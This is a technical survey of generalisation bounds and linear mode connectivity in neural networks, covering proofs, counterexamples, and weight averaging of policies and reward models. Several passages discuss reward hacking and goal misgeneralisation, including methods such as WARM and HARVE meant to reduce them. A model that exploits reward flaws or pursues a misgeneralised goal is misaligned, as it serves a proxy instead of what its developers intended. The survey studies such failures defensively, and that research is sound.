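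One study treats the randomness in a model's answer as noise drawn in advance, so that the answer becomes a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights. To make the network's description short enough, the researchers train a teacher from a base model with 4 billion parameters, then train a student to imitate it by changing very few numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The bound counts only the length of the student's description, so the teacher's size does not affect it. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. With 95% confidence, their true accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries exceeds the base model's by at least 9 to 51 percentage points. The guaranteed accuracies are 6 to 11 points below the measured ones. The guarantee does not cover the teachers, and nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed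 this far without losing their gains.

A developer who only wants to certify accuracy can more simply test the policy on prompts that played no part in training. The policy then counts as chosen in advance, so the bound doesn't depend on its description length. With 4,096 fresh prompts and 64 answers to each, Zhu, Alur and Kang's formula gives a certified accuracy about 2.4 points below the measured accuracy, without any compression. The formula also applies to a different distribution of prompts if the developer has labelled examples from it. Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why a network that fits its training data also does well on new data.

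### Rare harms and new situations

Both kinds of bound concern averages, so they give little assurance about rare harms, and they tighten slowly as data are added. With the 2.5 million examples of the database task, the formula leaves an uncertainty of about 0.0008, or one prompt in 1,300, even for a policy chosen in advance. A sharper inequality applies if a failure never occurred in the training data, but for a policy with a 6,400-bit description it still allows the failure on about one prompt in 570. A harm that the reward does not score, such as a security hole that the tests miss in an otherwise correct program, is not counted in the average.

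The bounds from training data also require new prompts to come from the same distribution as the training prompts. The mouse that always goes to the corner finds the cheese in 99% of new mazes from the training distribution, and a bound could certify a success rate of nearly 99%. Goal misgeneralisation can therefore occur even with an excellent generalisation bound.

### Which solutions training finds

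The theorem about the mouse shows that a bad policy is among those that training might return. It doesn't establish whether training would return it, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out any tendency of gradient descent to favor some policies over others with similar scores. A guarantee that allows for every policy with a good score has to hold for the worst of them. Proving a stronger guarantee without testing every situation requires some fact about which of these policies training tends to produce.

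Compression bounds already rely on such a fact, that trained networks have short descriptions. Finzi and colleagues can measure how short these descriptions are and partly explain why. The information a network takes from its data is at most about the area between its loss curve during training and its final loss. In the models they examined, this area grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so larger networks contained less information per parameter. They also argue that larger networks tolerate coarser rounding of their weights if the loss has high curvature in only a few directions, and they found that curvature does fall off quickly from one direction to the next. But they can't explain why the loss curve or the curvature has this form, so nobody can yet derive the short description from the training procedure.

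Different policies can achieve the same good training score, so theorists study regularities that appear across many trained networks. One example is linear mode connectivity, which means that there is no loss barrier on the straight line between two networks' weights. If theorists could prove that a regularity follows from how developers train networks, they could use it in a proof to rule out some of the policies that fit a good training score.

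## Linear mode connectivity and the attempts to prove it

One can average the weights θ_a and θ_b of two networks with the same architecture, or mix them in any other proportion. The mixtures lie on the straight line between θ_a and θ_b. They often perform about as well as the original networks, even though neither training run produced any of them. Practitioners rely on this when they merge models, including models trained on rewards.

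The loss barrier measures how badly the mixtures fail. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, define it as

B(θ_a, θ_b) = max { L(λθ_a + (1 − λ)θ_b) − [λL(θ_a) + (1 − λ)L(θ_b)] },

where L is the loss and the maximum runs over all λ from 0 to 1. The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one end of the line to the other. Linear mode connectivity means that B is zero or close to it. In plain mode connectivity, which is a weaker property, the low-loss path between the two networks may bend.

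Definitions of the barrier differ in what they subtract from the loss on the line. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, subtract the higher of the two end losses, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) subtracts their average. If the loss rises evenly from 1 at one end to 3 at the other, the barrier is 1 by the definition that uses the average and 0 by the other two. The choice matters little when both networks have about the same loss.

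### Reordering the units

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's list of weights but not the function it computes. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 512 units has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ orderings.

The smallest example has one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each unit multiplies x by its hidden weight, replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU function), and multiplies what is left by its output weight. With hidden weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), the network computes

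f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

Swapping the units gives hidden weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1), and the network still computes x. But averaging the two networks makes every weight 0, so the average computes 0 for every input. In general, the mixture with proportion λ computes (2λ − 1)²x. If the correct answer is x and the inputs are 1 and −1, the squared error rises from 0 at the two original networks to 1 at their average, so the barrier is 1. Swapping one network's units back makes the two networks identical and removes the barrier.

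Nothing makes two independent training runs put the same feature in the same unit. Even if the two networks learn exactly the same features, averaging their weights may produce a useless network unless the units of one are first reordered to match the other.

### Where researchers have found low barriers

Networks that share the early part of their training tend to stay connected, a tendency Frankle and colleagues studied in *Linear mode connectivity and the lottery ticket hypothesis* (2020). According to Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025), a short period of shared training is enough to make the resulting networks linearly connected. Their units don't need to be reordered, presumably because each unit's role is already set when the copies separate.

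Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model also tend to be connected, as Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang observed in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020). In a recent example, Yang and colleagues mixed models that answer directly with models that first reason at length, and measured the average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Share of the reasoning model | 0% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
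|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with 4 billion parameters | 78.4 | 81.0 | 85.3 | 89.9 | 88.2 |
| Pair with 7 billion parameters | 34.6 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 66.2 | 67.3 |

Five of the six mixtures had a higher average score than linear interpolation between the two models would give. The exception, the smaller pair at 30%, fell about 0.3 points short. Results on individual problem sets were less regular. On one set of competition problems, the equal mixture of the larger pair got 20% right, the same as the weaker model, while the stronger model got 43%.

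Independent runs are the hardest case because they share neither weights nor an ordering of units. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in *The role of permutation invariance in linear mode connectivity of neural networks* (2022) that reordering the units is enough to connect such runs linearly. As Ito and colleagues informally state the conjecture, for any two sufficiently wide networks there is, with high probability, a permutation of one network's units that makes the loss barrier between the two small.

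*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2023) presented ways to search for this permutation. One of them, weight matching, looks for the reordering that brings the two sets of weights closest together. It worked only for very wide networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-20 had to be 4 and 32 times their normal widths, respectively, before permutations lowered the barrier enough. A network 32 times as wide has roughly a thousand times as many weights.

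A small example shows why the conjecture needs its condition about width. Let the inputs be the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and let the correct output be 1 for each. Two networks, each with two ReLU units and output weights of 1, solve this task. Network A has hidden weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and network B has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Averaging them gives hidden weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which produce 0 for the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1). Reordering B's units before averaging gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which produce 0 for the other two inputs. The two networks agree on all the data and have weights of the same size, but no ordering removes the barrier between them.

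### Connectivity from width alone

One explanation for the role of width was that wider networks have more permutations to choose from. Ito and colleagues tested this by averaging wide networks without reordering their units. The networks classified handwritten digits, pictures of clothing or the CIFAR-10 photographs. At 16 to 32 times the normal width, the average of two independently trained networks was only 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. In three of the four experiments, accuracy fell more on average with weight matching than with no reordering, though the results varied a lot between runs. Reordering the units at random before averaging also did little harm.

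The four-point problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the networks have four units instead of two, A uses the first two, B uses the last two, and all the other weights are zero. Averaging halves every weight, and each contribution passes through one hidden weight and one output weight, so it shrinks to a quarter of its original size. The average therefore outputs 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for every input, and doubling the output makes it correct.

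Ito and colleagues found approximately the same pattern in their networks. At layer ℓ, the output of the mixture is close to

λ^ℓ · (output of network a) + (1 − λ)^ℓ · (output of network b).

This requires each network's weights to respond very little to the other's hidden activity, since otherwise cross terms would appear. For an even mixture of two eleven-layer networks, the formula gives the average of their outputs, divided by 1,024. The division leaves the highest-scoring class unchanged but makes the network far less confident, so the loss is high. Ito and colleagues therefore rescaled the outputs before computing the loss, using a factor fitted on a fifth of the test data. After rescaling, the barriers were between 0.01 and 0.09. Without rescaling, the loss stayed above that of the original networks, so these networks satisfy the standard definition only if the rescaling counts as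 part of the merge.

The effect also depends on the training method. It requires weight matrices of low rank, which act on only a few directions of their input. When the researchers weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower the rank, the connectivity disappeared.

### Transformers and their wider symmetries

For transformers, the architecture of current language models, reordering units leaves a substantial barrier. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, attribute this to symmetries that permutations do not cover. An attention head, the component that decides how much one token draws on another, uses only the product of its query weights and its key weights. Doubling the query weights and halving the key weights therefore changes nothing, and neither does inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between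 them. The layers also pass information through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. A normalisation step rescales the whole list before each layer reads it, so the stream can be rotated without changing the output if the weights that read from it and write to it are rotated too.

Theus and colleagues compared several ways of aligning two independently trained networks. Their most effective method, learned matching, uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation and the permutations to lower the loss of the mixtures. The table gives the loss barrier on test data for vision transformers, which classify images, and for a small six-layer GPT-2-style language model.

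| Alignment | Images, 10 classes | Images, 100 classes | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The search optimises nearly the same quantity that the table reports, but this doesn't invalidate the zeros, because the transformations leave each network's function unchanged. The aligned networks are therefore as good as the originals, and the straight line between them has low loss. For text, a barrier of 4.35 means that the worst mixture gives the correct next token about 1/77 of the probability expected from the two ends, as a geometric average, while a barrier of 0.41 means it gives about two thirds.

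In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied this method to GPT-2 models of about 30 million parameters on five text collections and still found barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 along the straight line. When they let the path bend once, at a point they also trained, the barriers fell to between 0.01 and 0.06. For these models, the evidence is therefore much better for a bent low-loss path than for a straight one.

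*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging* transforms both networks instead of aligning one to the other, and uses more of the symmetries inside attention heads. It reports barriers close to zero for language models with 160 million parameters. In the Pythia family, the barrier stayed low up to 6.9 billion parameters, but OLMo-7B, which is almost the same size, had a markedly higher barrier. The paper suggests that training data, initialisation and the course of optimisation may matter as well as scale, but nobody has identified which of these explains the difference.

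Some transformers also have fewer symmetries. Many recent language models use rotary encodings, which mark the positions of tokens by rotating their queries and keys. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that the matrix inserted between query and key weights must then commute with these rotations. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of free values in the matrix from 4,096 to 64. They also prove that, apart from exceptional weights, such an attention layer has no symmetries beyond those they list. The proof identifies the available alignments but does not establish that any of them gives a low barrier. In their experiments, connectivity depended strongly on the kind of position encoding.

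### Proofs for special cases

*Proving linear mode connectivity of neural networks via optimal transport* (Ferbach and colleagues, 2023) contains the result closest to Entezari and colleagues' conjecture. It states that two sufficiently wide two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent are linearly connected with high probability, after a suitable reordering of their units. In a very wide network, each unit has only a tiny influence on the output, so the units behave almost like independent draws from one distribution, and two training runs resemble two large samples from it. Optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently, bounds how far apart the matched units are. If every matched pair has nearly the same weights, each averaged unit computes nearly the same thing as the two units it came from, so the averaged network computes nearly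 the same thing as the two original networks.

The width that suffices depends on the number of weights per unit. If each unit has d weights, with d at least 3, the typical distance between matched units in two samples of n units each shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). Halving the distance takes 8 times as many units when d is 3 and about a million times as many when d is 20. The distance can shrink faster if the weights lie close to a lower-dimensional set. The argument also assumes the units are nearly independent, which is hard to justify in a deep network, where training adapts each layer to the others.

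A simpler argument applies if training barely moves the weights. Near a starting point θ₀, the output of a network is approximately

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

which is linear in the weights. The usual losses are convex functions of the output, so the loss is then convex in the weights, and two runs from the same θ₀ have no barrier between them. If the approximation changes the loss by at most e anywhere on the line, the barrier is at most 2e. This gives a plausible reason why fine-tuned models are connected, since they often stay near the pretrained model. However, nobody can assume that e is small for a model that has changed a great deal, and the features of a network stay fixed in this regime, whereas real networks learn new ones. Runs from different starting points have different linear approximations, so the argument does not connect them. Tran and colleagues mention theoretical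 work suggesting that, for very wide networks, permutation may already align two random initialisations before training begins.

Zhou and colleagues looked inside the networks instead, in *Going beyond linear mode connectivity* (2023). They call two networks layerwise linearly connected if the output of every layer of a mixture is the same mixture of the two networks' outputs at that layer. Linear mode connectivity follows, because the final outputs mix linearly and the loss is convex in them. To see when this happens, let W_a and W_b be the weights of one layer, and z_a and z_b the inputs it receives in the two networks. The mixture computes

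(λW_a + (1 − λ)W_b)(λz_a + (1 − λ)z_b),

which differs from λW_a z_a + (1 − λ)W_b z_b by exactly

λ(1 − λ)(W_a − W_b)(z_a − z_b).

So this last product must be zero. Mixing must also commute with the ReLU function, which it does if matched units are on for the same inputs. In the two-unit example with swapped units, one unit in each matched pair is on and the other is off for every input.

These conditions explain a low barrier between trained networks observed to satisfy them, but not why training produces such networks. They also don't cover every case. Ito and colleagues found that the condition on the weights fails in their wide networks without reordering, and that those networks are connected because outputs fade from layer to layer.

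Zhao and colleagues use symmetries to describe the whole set of perfect solutions for networks with square, invertible weight matrices and no ReLU or other nonlinearity. If such a network has two layers with one weight each, and the weights must multiply to 1, the solutions form a hyperbola, with both weights positive on one branch and both negative on the other. With l layers there are 2^(l−1) separate pieces, however wide the layers are. If the layers have at least two units, swapping two units in the same layer moves a solution from one piece to another, so permuting units can always put two solutions on the same piece. The path between them may still be curved.

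Zhao and colleagues move from curved paths to straight lines by bounding the curvature. According to their theorem, if two solutions at distance s lie on a curve of constant loss whose curvature is at most κ, every point on the straight line between them is within about κs²/8 of a point with that same loss. If the loss also changes slowly with the weights, the barrier is low. The printed theorem omits a necessary condition, that the curve must not take a long way round between the solutions. For example, if the curve is a circle of radius 1 with a gap of 0.2 between its ends, the theorem's bound is about 0.005, but the middle of the gap is 0.1 from the curve. Even with this condition added, the curves they construct from exact symmetries connect networks that compute the same function, while two independent training runs normally produce networks that compute slightly different functions.

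Another approach gives each unit a fixed identity, so no reordering is needed. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) study layers in which some of the weights, or an offset added to them, are fixed in advance and the same in every run. They ask how large the trainable weights must be for a given unit to compute a given feature. Suppose the hidden units of the two-unit network have fixed offsets of 1 and −1. Hidden weights of (1, −1) then require trainable weights of zero, while the swapped version, (−1, 1), requires trainable weights of (−2, 2), with a length of 2.83. If training favours small weights, it should reach the first arrangement every time.

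Bürgin and colleagues prove formulas for these costs when the inputs to a layer lie in a low-dimensional subspace. They show that formal asymmetry may have little effect in practice. For example, fixing the weight on one pixel of an image does not distinguish a unit much if neighbouring pixels carry the same information. They assume that training reaches the lowest-cost arrangement, and motivate this by weight decay and the known tendency of gradient methods towards small weights. The results also concern single layers of specially modified networks, so they do not explain why ordinary networks become connected after reordering.

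Zhang and colleagues ask whether connectivity depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Earlier work showed that if AdamW, a widely used optimiser, converges, the largest weight in its solution is below a certain limit. For Muon, a newer optimiser, the limit applies to how much a weight matrix can stretch a vector. Zhang and colleagues consider the set of all two-layer ReLU networks that fit the training data perfectly and stay within one optimiser's limit. They prove that this set is connected for each optimiser if the networks are wide enough.

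For Muon, the proof first merges units that are active on the same training inputs and have output weights of the same sign. If there are P possible patterns of activity, at most 2P units remain in use. In a network with 4P units, each of two solutions therefore fits into half of the units, and one can gradually shift the work from one half to the other. The four-unit version of the four-point problem works this way. The required width is very large even for small problems. For 100 training examples in three dimensions, P is typically about 9,900, so the theorem requires nearly 40,000 units. It guarantees only a continuous path, which may have many bends.

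For narrow networks, Zhang and colleagues prove the opposite. They construct data resembling the four-point problem, but less symmetrical, for which the limits of AdamW and Muon select different solutions. Any path between an AdamW solution and a Muon solution passes through a point where the loss, defined as half the sum of squared errors, is at least 1/2. The four-point problem illustrates why. To get from network A to network B, the hidden weights of some unit have to change sign along one axis. At that moment, no unit produces a positive output for one of the four inputs, so the error on that input is at least 1.

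### Why there is no general proof

A function is convex exactly when the barrier B is zero for every pair of points. The two-unit network shows that the loss of even a tiny network is not convex, so a proof that a barrier is zero cannot rely on convexity and has to be about particular pairs.

Some pairs of perfect solutions have a high barrier between them, even after their units are reordered. Consider a network with one hidden unit and no ReLU, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the correct output equals the input, the weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) are both perfect. Their average is (50.5, 0.505), which multiplies the input by about 25.5 and has a squared error of about 600 when the input is 1. Replacing 100 with a larger number, and 0.01 with its reciprocal, makes the barrier as high as one likes. Reordering cannot lower it because there is only one hidden unit. Zhao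 and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks of any depth whose last hidden layer uses ReLU or a similar function. Under a mild further assumption, they show that permuting that layer's units does not help either, but their theorem leaves open whether permuting other layers would. If the weights stay below a fixed size, the barrier between solutions that differ only by this rescaling is bounded, but the bound may be large.

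Stochastic gradient descent rarely ends at weights like (100, 0.01), so this counterexample does not contradict the experiments. But it shows that any true theorem about linear mode connectivity must use facts about which solutions the optimiser reaches. Zhao and colleagues suggest that gradient descent reaches only a small part of the set of solutions, and they cite experiments in which other optimisers found less connected solutions. Describing that part exactly would require a theory of deep network training that does not yet exist, and policy gradient methods lack the same kind of theory.

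A claim of linear mode connectivity without exceptions would be false, even if it covered only the solutions that training finds. *Git Re-Basin* includes a counterexample, and the AdamW and Muon construction is another. A theorem therefore needs assumptions about the data, the width or the optimiser that exclude such cases. So far, the assumptions that make a proof possible also exclude most networks in use. The proofs need two layers, extreme width, linear layers, nearly fixed features or layer properties that somebody has to measure first. Language models have dozens of layers, and their developers choose the width for performance and cost.

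Experiments cannot easily settle the conjecture either. A failed search doesn't refute the claim that a good permutation exists, because finding the best match of weights for several layers at once is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The informal conjecture also doesn't specify how wide a network must be, so its supporters can attribute any failure to insufficient width. A success shows only that one pair of networks is connected, though that is enough to merge that pair.

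### An observation presented as a theorem

Low barriers are so common that they are easily mistaken for a proven fact. Yang and colleagues wanted a theoretical reason why mixtures of their direct and reasoning models should work. Their appendix states as "Theorem 1", with credit to Neyshabur and colleagues, that models fine-tuned from one pretrained model stay in the same loss basin as that model. The statement places no limit on how long the fine-tuning lasts, how large the steps are or how different the tasks are. The paper then derives a corollary that any two such models are linearly connected, and applies it to its own pairs of models.

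Neyshabur and colleagues' paper is an experimental study of transfer learning, so Zhao and colleagues report its result as an observation about models trained from pretrained weights. An observation about certain models and tasks gives a reason to expect the same in others, but it does not imply a universal corollary.

The derivation has a second gap. Yang and colleagues describe a basin as a connected region of low loss, and argue that the line between two models in the basin stays inside it, "assuming" that the basin is approximately convex. But a connected region can be shaped like a horseshoe, where the line between the tips leaves the region. A convex region contains the line between any two of its points by definition, so the assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. The theorem about basins contributes only the claim that both models are in one region.

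The corollary is also false as a general statement. Juneja and colleagues found in *Linear connectivity reveals generalization strategies* (2023) that some text classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model have large barriers between them.

In the main text, Yang and colleagues instead infer linear mode connectivity from a measurement. The weights of their two models have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. But two sets of weights of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by 14% of that length, and similarity in direction does not limit the loss of the models between them. Suppose each layer of the two-unit network also contained 400 weights of 1 that served some other output and were the same in both versions. The original and swapped versions would then have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in both layers, and averaging them would still turn f(x) =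 x into 0. For Yang and colleagues' own models, the accuracies of the mixtures are better evidence than either the cosine similarity or the proof, because they come from testing the mixtures directly.

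## What linear mode connectivity tells us about models trained on rewards

Linear mode connectivity has no general proof, but researchers have merged both reward models and policies trained on different rewards. Others have asked whether a barrier between two models, or its absence, reveals how the models work.

### Rewarded soups

A single proxy reward fixes the trade-off between people's different wishes before training starts. Multi-objective reinforcement learning instead trains a separate policy for each weighting of several rewards, which takes a lot of compute when there are many weightings. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a method that needs less compute. They train a separate copy of the same pretrained model on each of N proxy rewards, then average the copies' weights in proportions λ₁, …, λ_N that add up to 1. The user picks the proportions after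 training by trying several mixtures on sample inputs and keeping the one that scores best on the user's own reward.

The method relies on two working hypotheses. The first extends linear mode connectivity to several rewards. If θᵢ is the copy trained on reward i, then for every reward R_k and all proportions,

R_k(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢ R_k(θᵢ).

If the loss is the negative of the reward, this means there is no barrier for any of the rewards. The mixture can still score lower than the better copy. If one copy scores 1 on some reward and the other scores 0, an even mixture only has to score 0.5.

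The second hypothesis is that the mixtures achieve every Pareto-optimal trade-off, where no other weights could raise one reward without lowering another. If this holds and the user's reward is a weighted average of the proxies, some mixture is optimal for that user. The guarantee fails if the proxies share a flaw, because then no average of them equals the true reward.

Ramé and colleagues compared the mixtures with policies trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards.

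| Task | Rewards | Mixtures compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Completeness, factuality | Slightly worse |
| Reddit summaries | Completeness, factuality | Slightly better |
| Image captions | Two measures of word overlap | Equal |
| Image generation | Two models of aesthetic taste | Better |
| Simulated walking | Speed, with and without a penalty on effort | Slightly worse |

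The first hypothesis held in all these cases. In image generation, a mixture with 10% or 20% of the second copy even beat the first copy on the reward the first copy was trained on. The method worked less well when the rewards conflicted more. In captioning, direct training did better when one reward was METEOR, a measure that also counts synonyms, and in image generation, results got worse when the team added a reward that was inversely correlated with image quality.

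The evidence for the second hypothesis is weaker because nobody knows the true Pareto-optimal policies for these tasks, and direct training is only a substitute for them. The mixtures beat direct training in image generation, so direct training can fall short of the optimum. Matching it on other tasks therefore doesn't prove that the mixtures are optimal.

### The case with a proof

The proof in *Rewarded soups* covers rewards that are quadratic functions of the weights, with each copy at the maximum of its own reward. Suppose there is one weight θ and the rewards are

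R₁(θ) = 1 − θ² and R₂(θ) = 1 − 3(θ − 1)².

The two copies are then at θ = 0 and θ = 1, and a mixture with share λ of the second copy is at θ = λ. Its score on R₁ is 1 − λ², which exceeds the interpolated score, 1 − λ, by λ(1 − λ). The excess on R₂ is 3λ(1 − λ). Neither excess is negative, so the first hypothesis holds. Increasing θ from 0 to 1 raises R₂ and lowers R₁, while moving further below 0 or above 1 lowers both. The mixtures are therefore exactly the Pareto-optimal weights, so the second hypothesis also holds.

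A user who values both rewards equally should choose λ = 0.75, where the average score is 0.625. The even mixture scores 0.5, because R₂ falls off more steeply than R₁. The best proportions depend on the curvatures of the two rewards as well as on what the user wants.

With many weights, the mixtures are still optimal if each reward curves equally in every direction. If the curvature varies, each direction may need its own proportion, but a mixture has only one. Suppose the copies are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), with rewards

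R₁ = 1 − 0.9x² − 0.1y² and R₂ = 1 − 0.1(x − 1)² − 0.9(y − 1)².

The even mixture scores 0.75 on both rewards, while the weights (0.1, 0.9) score 0.91 on both. The second hypothesis is therefore false here, and the paper proves only a limit on the shortfall. For a user who values both rewards equally, if each copy scores Δ below the maximum on the other's reward, the shortfall is at most

Δ · (M − 1)² / (4(M + 1)²),

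where M is the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction. In the example, Δ is 1 and M is 9, so the limit is 0.16, which is exactly the gap. It never exceeds Δ/4. The theorem requires the matrices of second derivatives (the Hessians) to be diagonal in a common basis, so that the two rewards' curvatures can be compared direction by direction.

The proof cannot explain why real networks are connected, because it assumes that the rewards are concave in the weights, and a concave function satisfies the first hypothesis by definition. A quadratic approximation is reasonable when the copies stay close together, but the theorem does not ensure that they do. In two tasks, doubling the length of training did not break the connection. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that connectivity is an empirical finding without full theoretical guarantees, so they call their hypotheses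 "working hypotheses".

### Averaging reward models

Weight averaging can also be applied to reward models as a defence against reward hacking. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models, average their weights, and train the policy on the result. In summarisation, a policy trained this way had a win rate of 79.4% against a policy trained on a single reward model. The averaging relies on fine-tuned weights remaining linearly connected when the models share their pretraining, which *WARM* describes as an observation.

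Weight averaging aims to give the benefits of an ensemble, which averages the scores of several models, while running only one model. *Rewarded soups* argues that this can work when two sets of weights are close. The first-order differences then cancel, so the output of the model with mixed weights differs from the same mixture of the separate models' outputs by an amount of the order of the squared distance between the weights. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found this near-linearity at each layer they examined in models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on different tasks, even though the models were not connected in loss. Their attempt at a proof links it to a flat loss and a short distance between the models. For reward models, near-linearity would mean that the averaged model's score is close to the average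 of the separate scores. Finding it on human comparisons would not establish that it holds for the unfamiliar answers that policy training moves towards.

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces only the errors that differ between models. If four reward models have independent errors with standard deviation 1, the error of their average score has standard deviation 0.5. But if all four also add a point for length, so does their average, and a policy can still exploit that point. Roger Montti, reporting on the work for Search Engine Journal, quotes its acknowledgement that the method does not remove every spurious correlation or bias in the preference data. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) cites experiments in which ordinary ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it.

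Later work has tried to remove particular flaws from reward models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models and found severe failures in some categories of reward hacking. Its method takes pairs of good and hacked answers, finds the internal directions associated with the hacking, and removes them from the vector that computes the final score. The models then preferred the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often in the targeted categories. The method requires examples of a flaw, so it can only target flaws that are already known.

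### Which training methods end in one basin

Merging policies also depends on whether different training methods lead to connected solutions. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematical solutions written by a stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates all the solutions. RIFT weights them by their reward, and offline GRPO weights them by how their reward compares with that of other solutions to the same problem. DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, minimises

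−log σ(β · [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]),

where y₊ is the preferred solution and y₋ the rejected one.

The team measured the loss on the bare correct answer directly after a school mathematics problem. The loss rose steadily from 2.06 to 4.93 along the line from SFT to offline GRPO, and fell steadily from 4.93 to 2.25 along the line from offline GRPO to RIFT. They conclude that all three models are in one basin. From RIFT to DPO, they report a sharp barrier in the second half of the line, with losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64.

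These numbers do not clearly show a barrier in the usual sense, because 8.64 is the DPO model's own loss. If the three values belong to mixtures with 50%, 75% and 100% of the DPO model, linear interpolation of the loss would give 5.45, 7.04 and 8.64. Only the second reported value is higher than its interpolated value, by 0.02. On the line from SFT to offline GRPO, a steady rise was also counted as evidence for a shared basin.

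Nikolich and colleagues caution that the measure depends on answer length. The DPO model writes long answers, with a median of 5,100 characters on correctly solved competition problems compared with 1,100 for SFT, so it gives a low probability to an answer without any working. It had the highest loss but solved 93.5% of the school problems, more than any other method. Nikolich and colleagues maintain that mixing destroys the solution even after allowing for length, but the accuracy of the mixtures would be a better test. DPO also used a learning rate ten times smaller and about a fortieth as many training examples, so its distance from the other methods may not be due to its formula.

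The direction of a weight update is a poor guide to connectivity. The updates from two SFT runs with different random seeds had a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, yet the loss at their midpoint rose by only 0.004. This weakens another conclusion in the paper, that online GRPO leaves the shared basin. Online GRPO trains on solutions the model generates itself, as RLHF usually does, and its update was almost perpendicular to that of SFT. This shows that the updates differ in direction, but establishing a barrier requires measuring the loss along the line between the two models.

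### Barriers and the features that models use

Two models can perform equally well on the same data by using different features. For example, one image classifier might recognise a cow by its shape and another by the grass behind it. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) formalise this by considering interventions that each change one attribute of the input, such as the background. A model is invariant to an intervention if the intervention does not increase its loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions.

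Their central conjecture is that two models with low loss on a dataset must be mechanistically dissimilar if they cannot be linearly connected on it, even after allowing for symmetries of the architecture. They describe this as demonstrated in the abstract, but their evidence is mainly experimental.

In one experiment, researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, and the box's position indicated the correct class. Networks trained with the box relied on it, and networks trained without it ignored it. The two kinds of network were connected by curved paths along which loss stayed low, but loss did not stay low along straight paths between them, even after the researchers reordered the units. The researchers also took a network that relied on the box and fine-tuned it on photographs without the box. With small and medium learning rates, the network usually stayed connected to the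 original by a straight path of low loss and still relied on the box.

They then designed a fine-tuning method that creates a barrier between the fine-tuned network and the original, and penalises differences between the internal representations of images with and without the box. The table gives accuracies for networks trained on images of which 60% contained the box, then fine-tuned with 2,500 clean images.

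| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Informative box on a random photograph | 83.4% | 8.8% |

In the last row, the correct class is the one the box indicates, so a high score means the network follows the box. Ordinary fine-tuning looked successful on clean images, but the network still followed the box when it was present. These experiments involved only image classifiers, but if reward training behaves similarly, a policy that stays connected to its reference policy may also keep relying on the misleading features that the reference policy used.

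A barrier indicates that two networks differ, but not that one improves on the other. Without the penalty on representations, some networks learned to avoid the class that the misleading cue indicated, so the cue still influenced them. A barrier can also be a false alarm, because the search for the best reordering is approximate. The four-point problem shows that the conjecture needs some condition on width or training. In that problem, changing the axis or sign of an input always gives another of the four points, and both networks are correct on all four. The networks are therefore mechanistically similar, yet no reordering connects them.

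### What a flat loss leaves open

A developer would need the converse of the conjecture to certify that two models share behaviour. Suppose one model has passed extensive tests and a new model is linearly connected to it. If connection implied the same features, the new model would share the tested model's invariances. The conjecture doesn't establish this, because it only applies when there is a barrier between the models.

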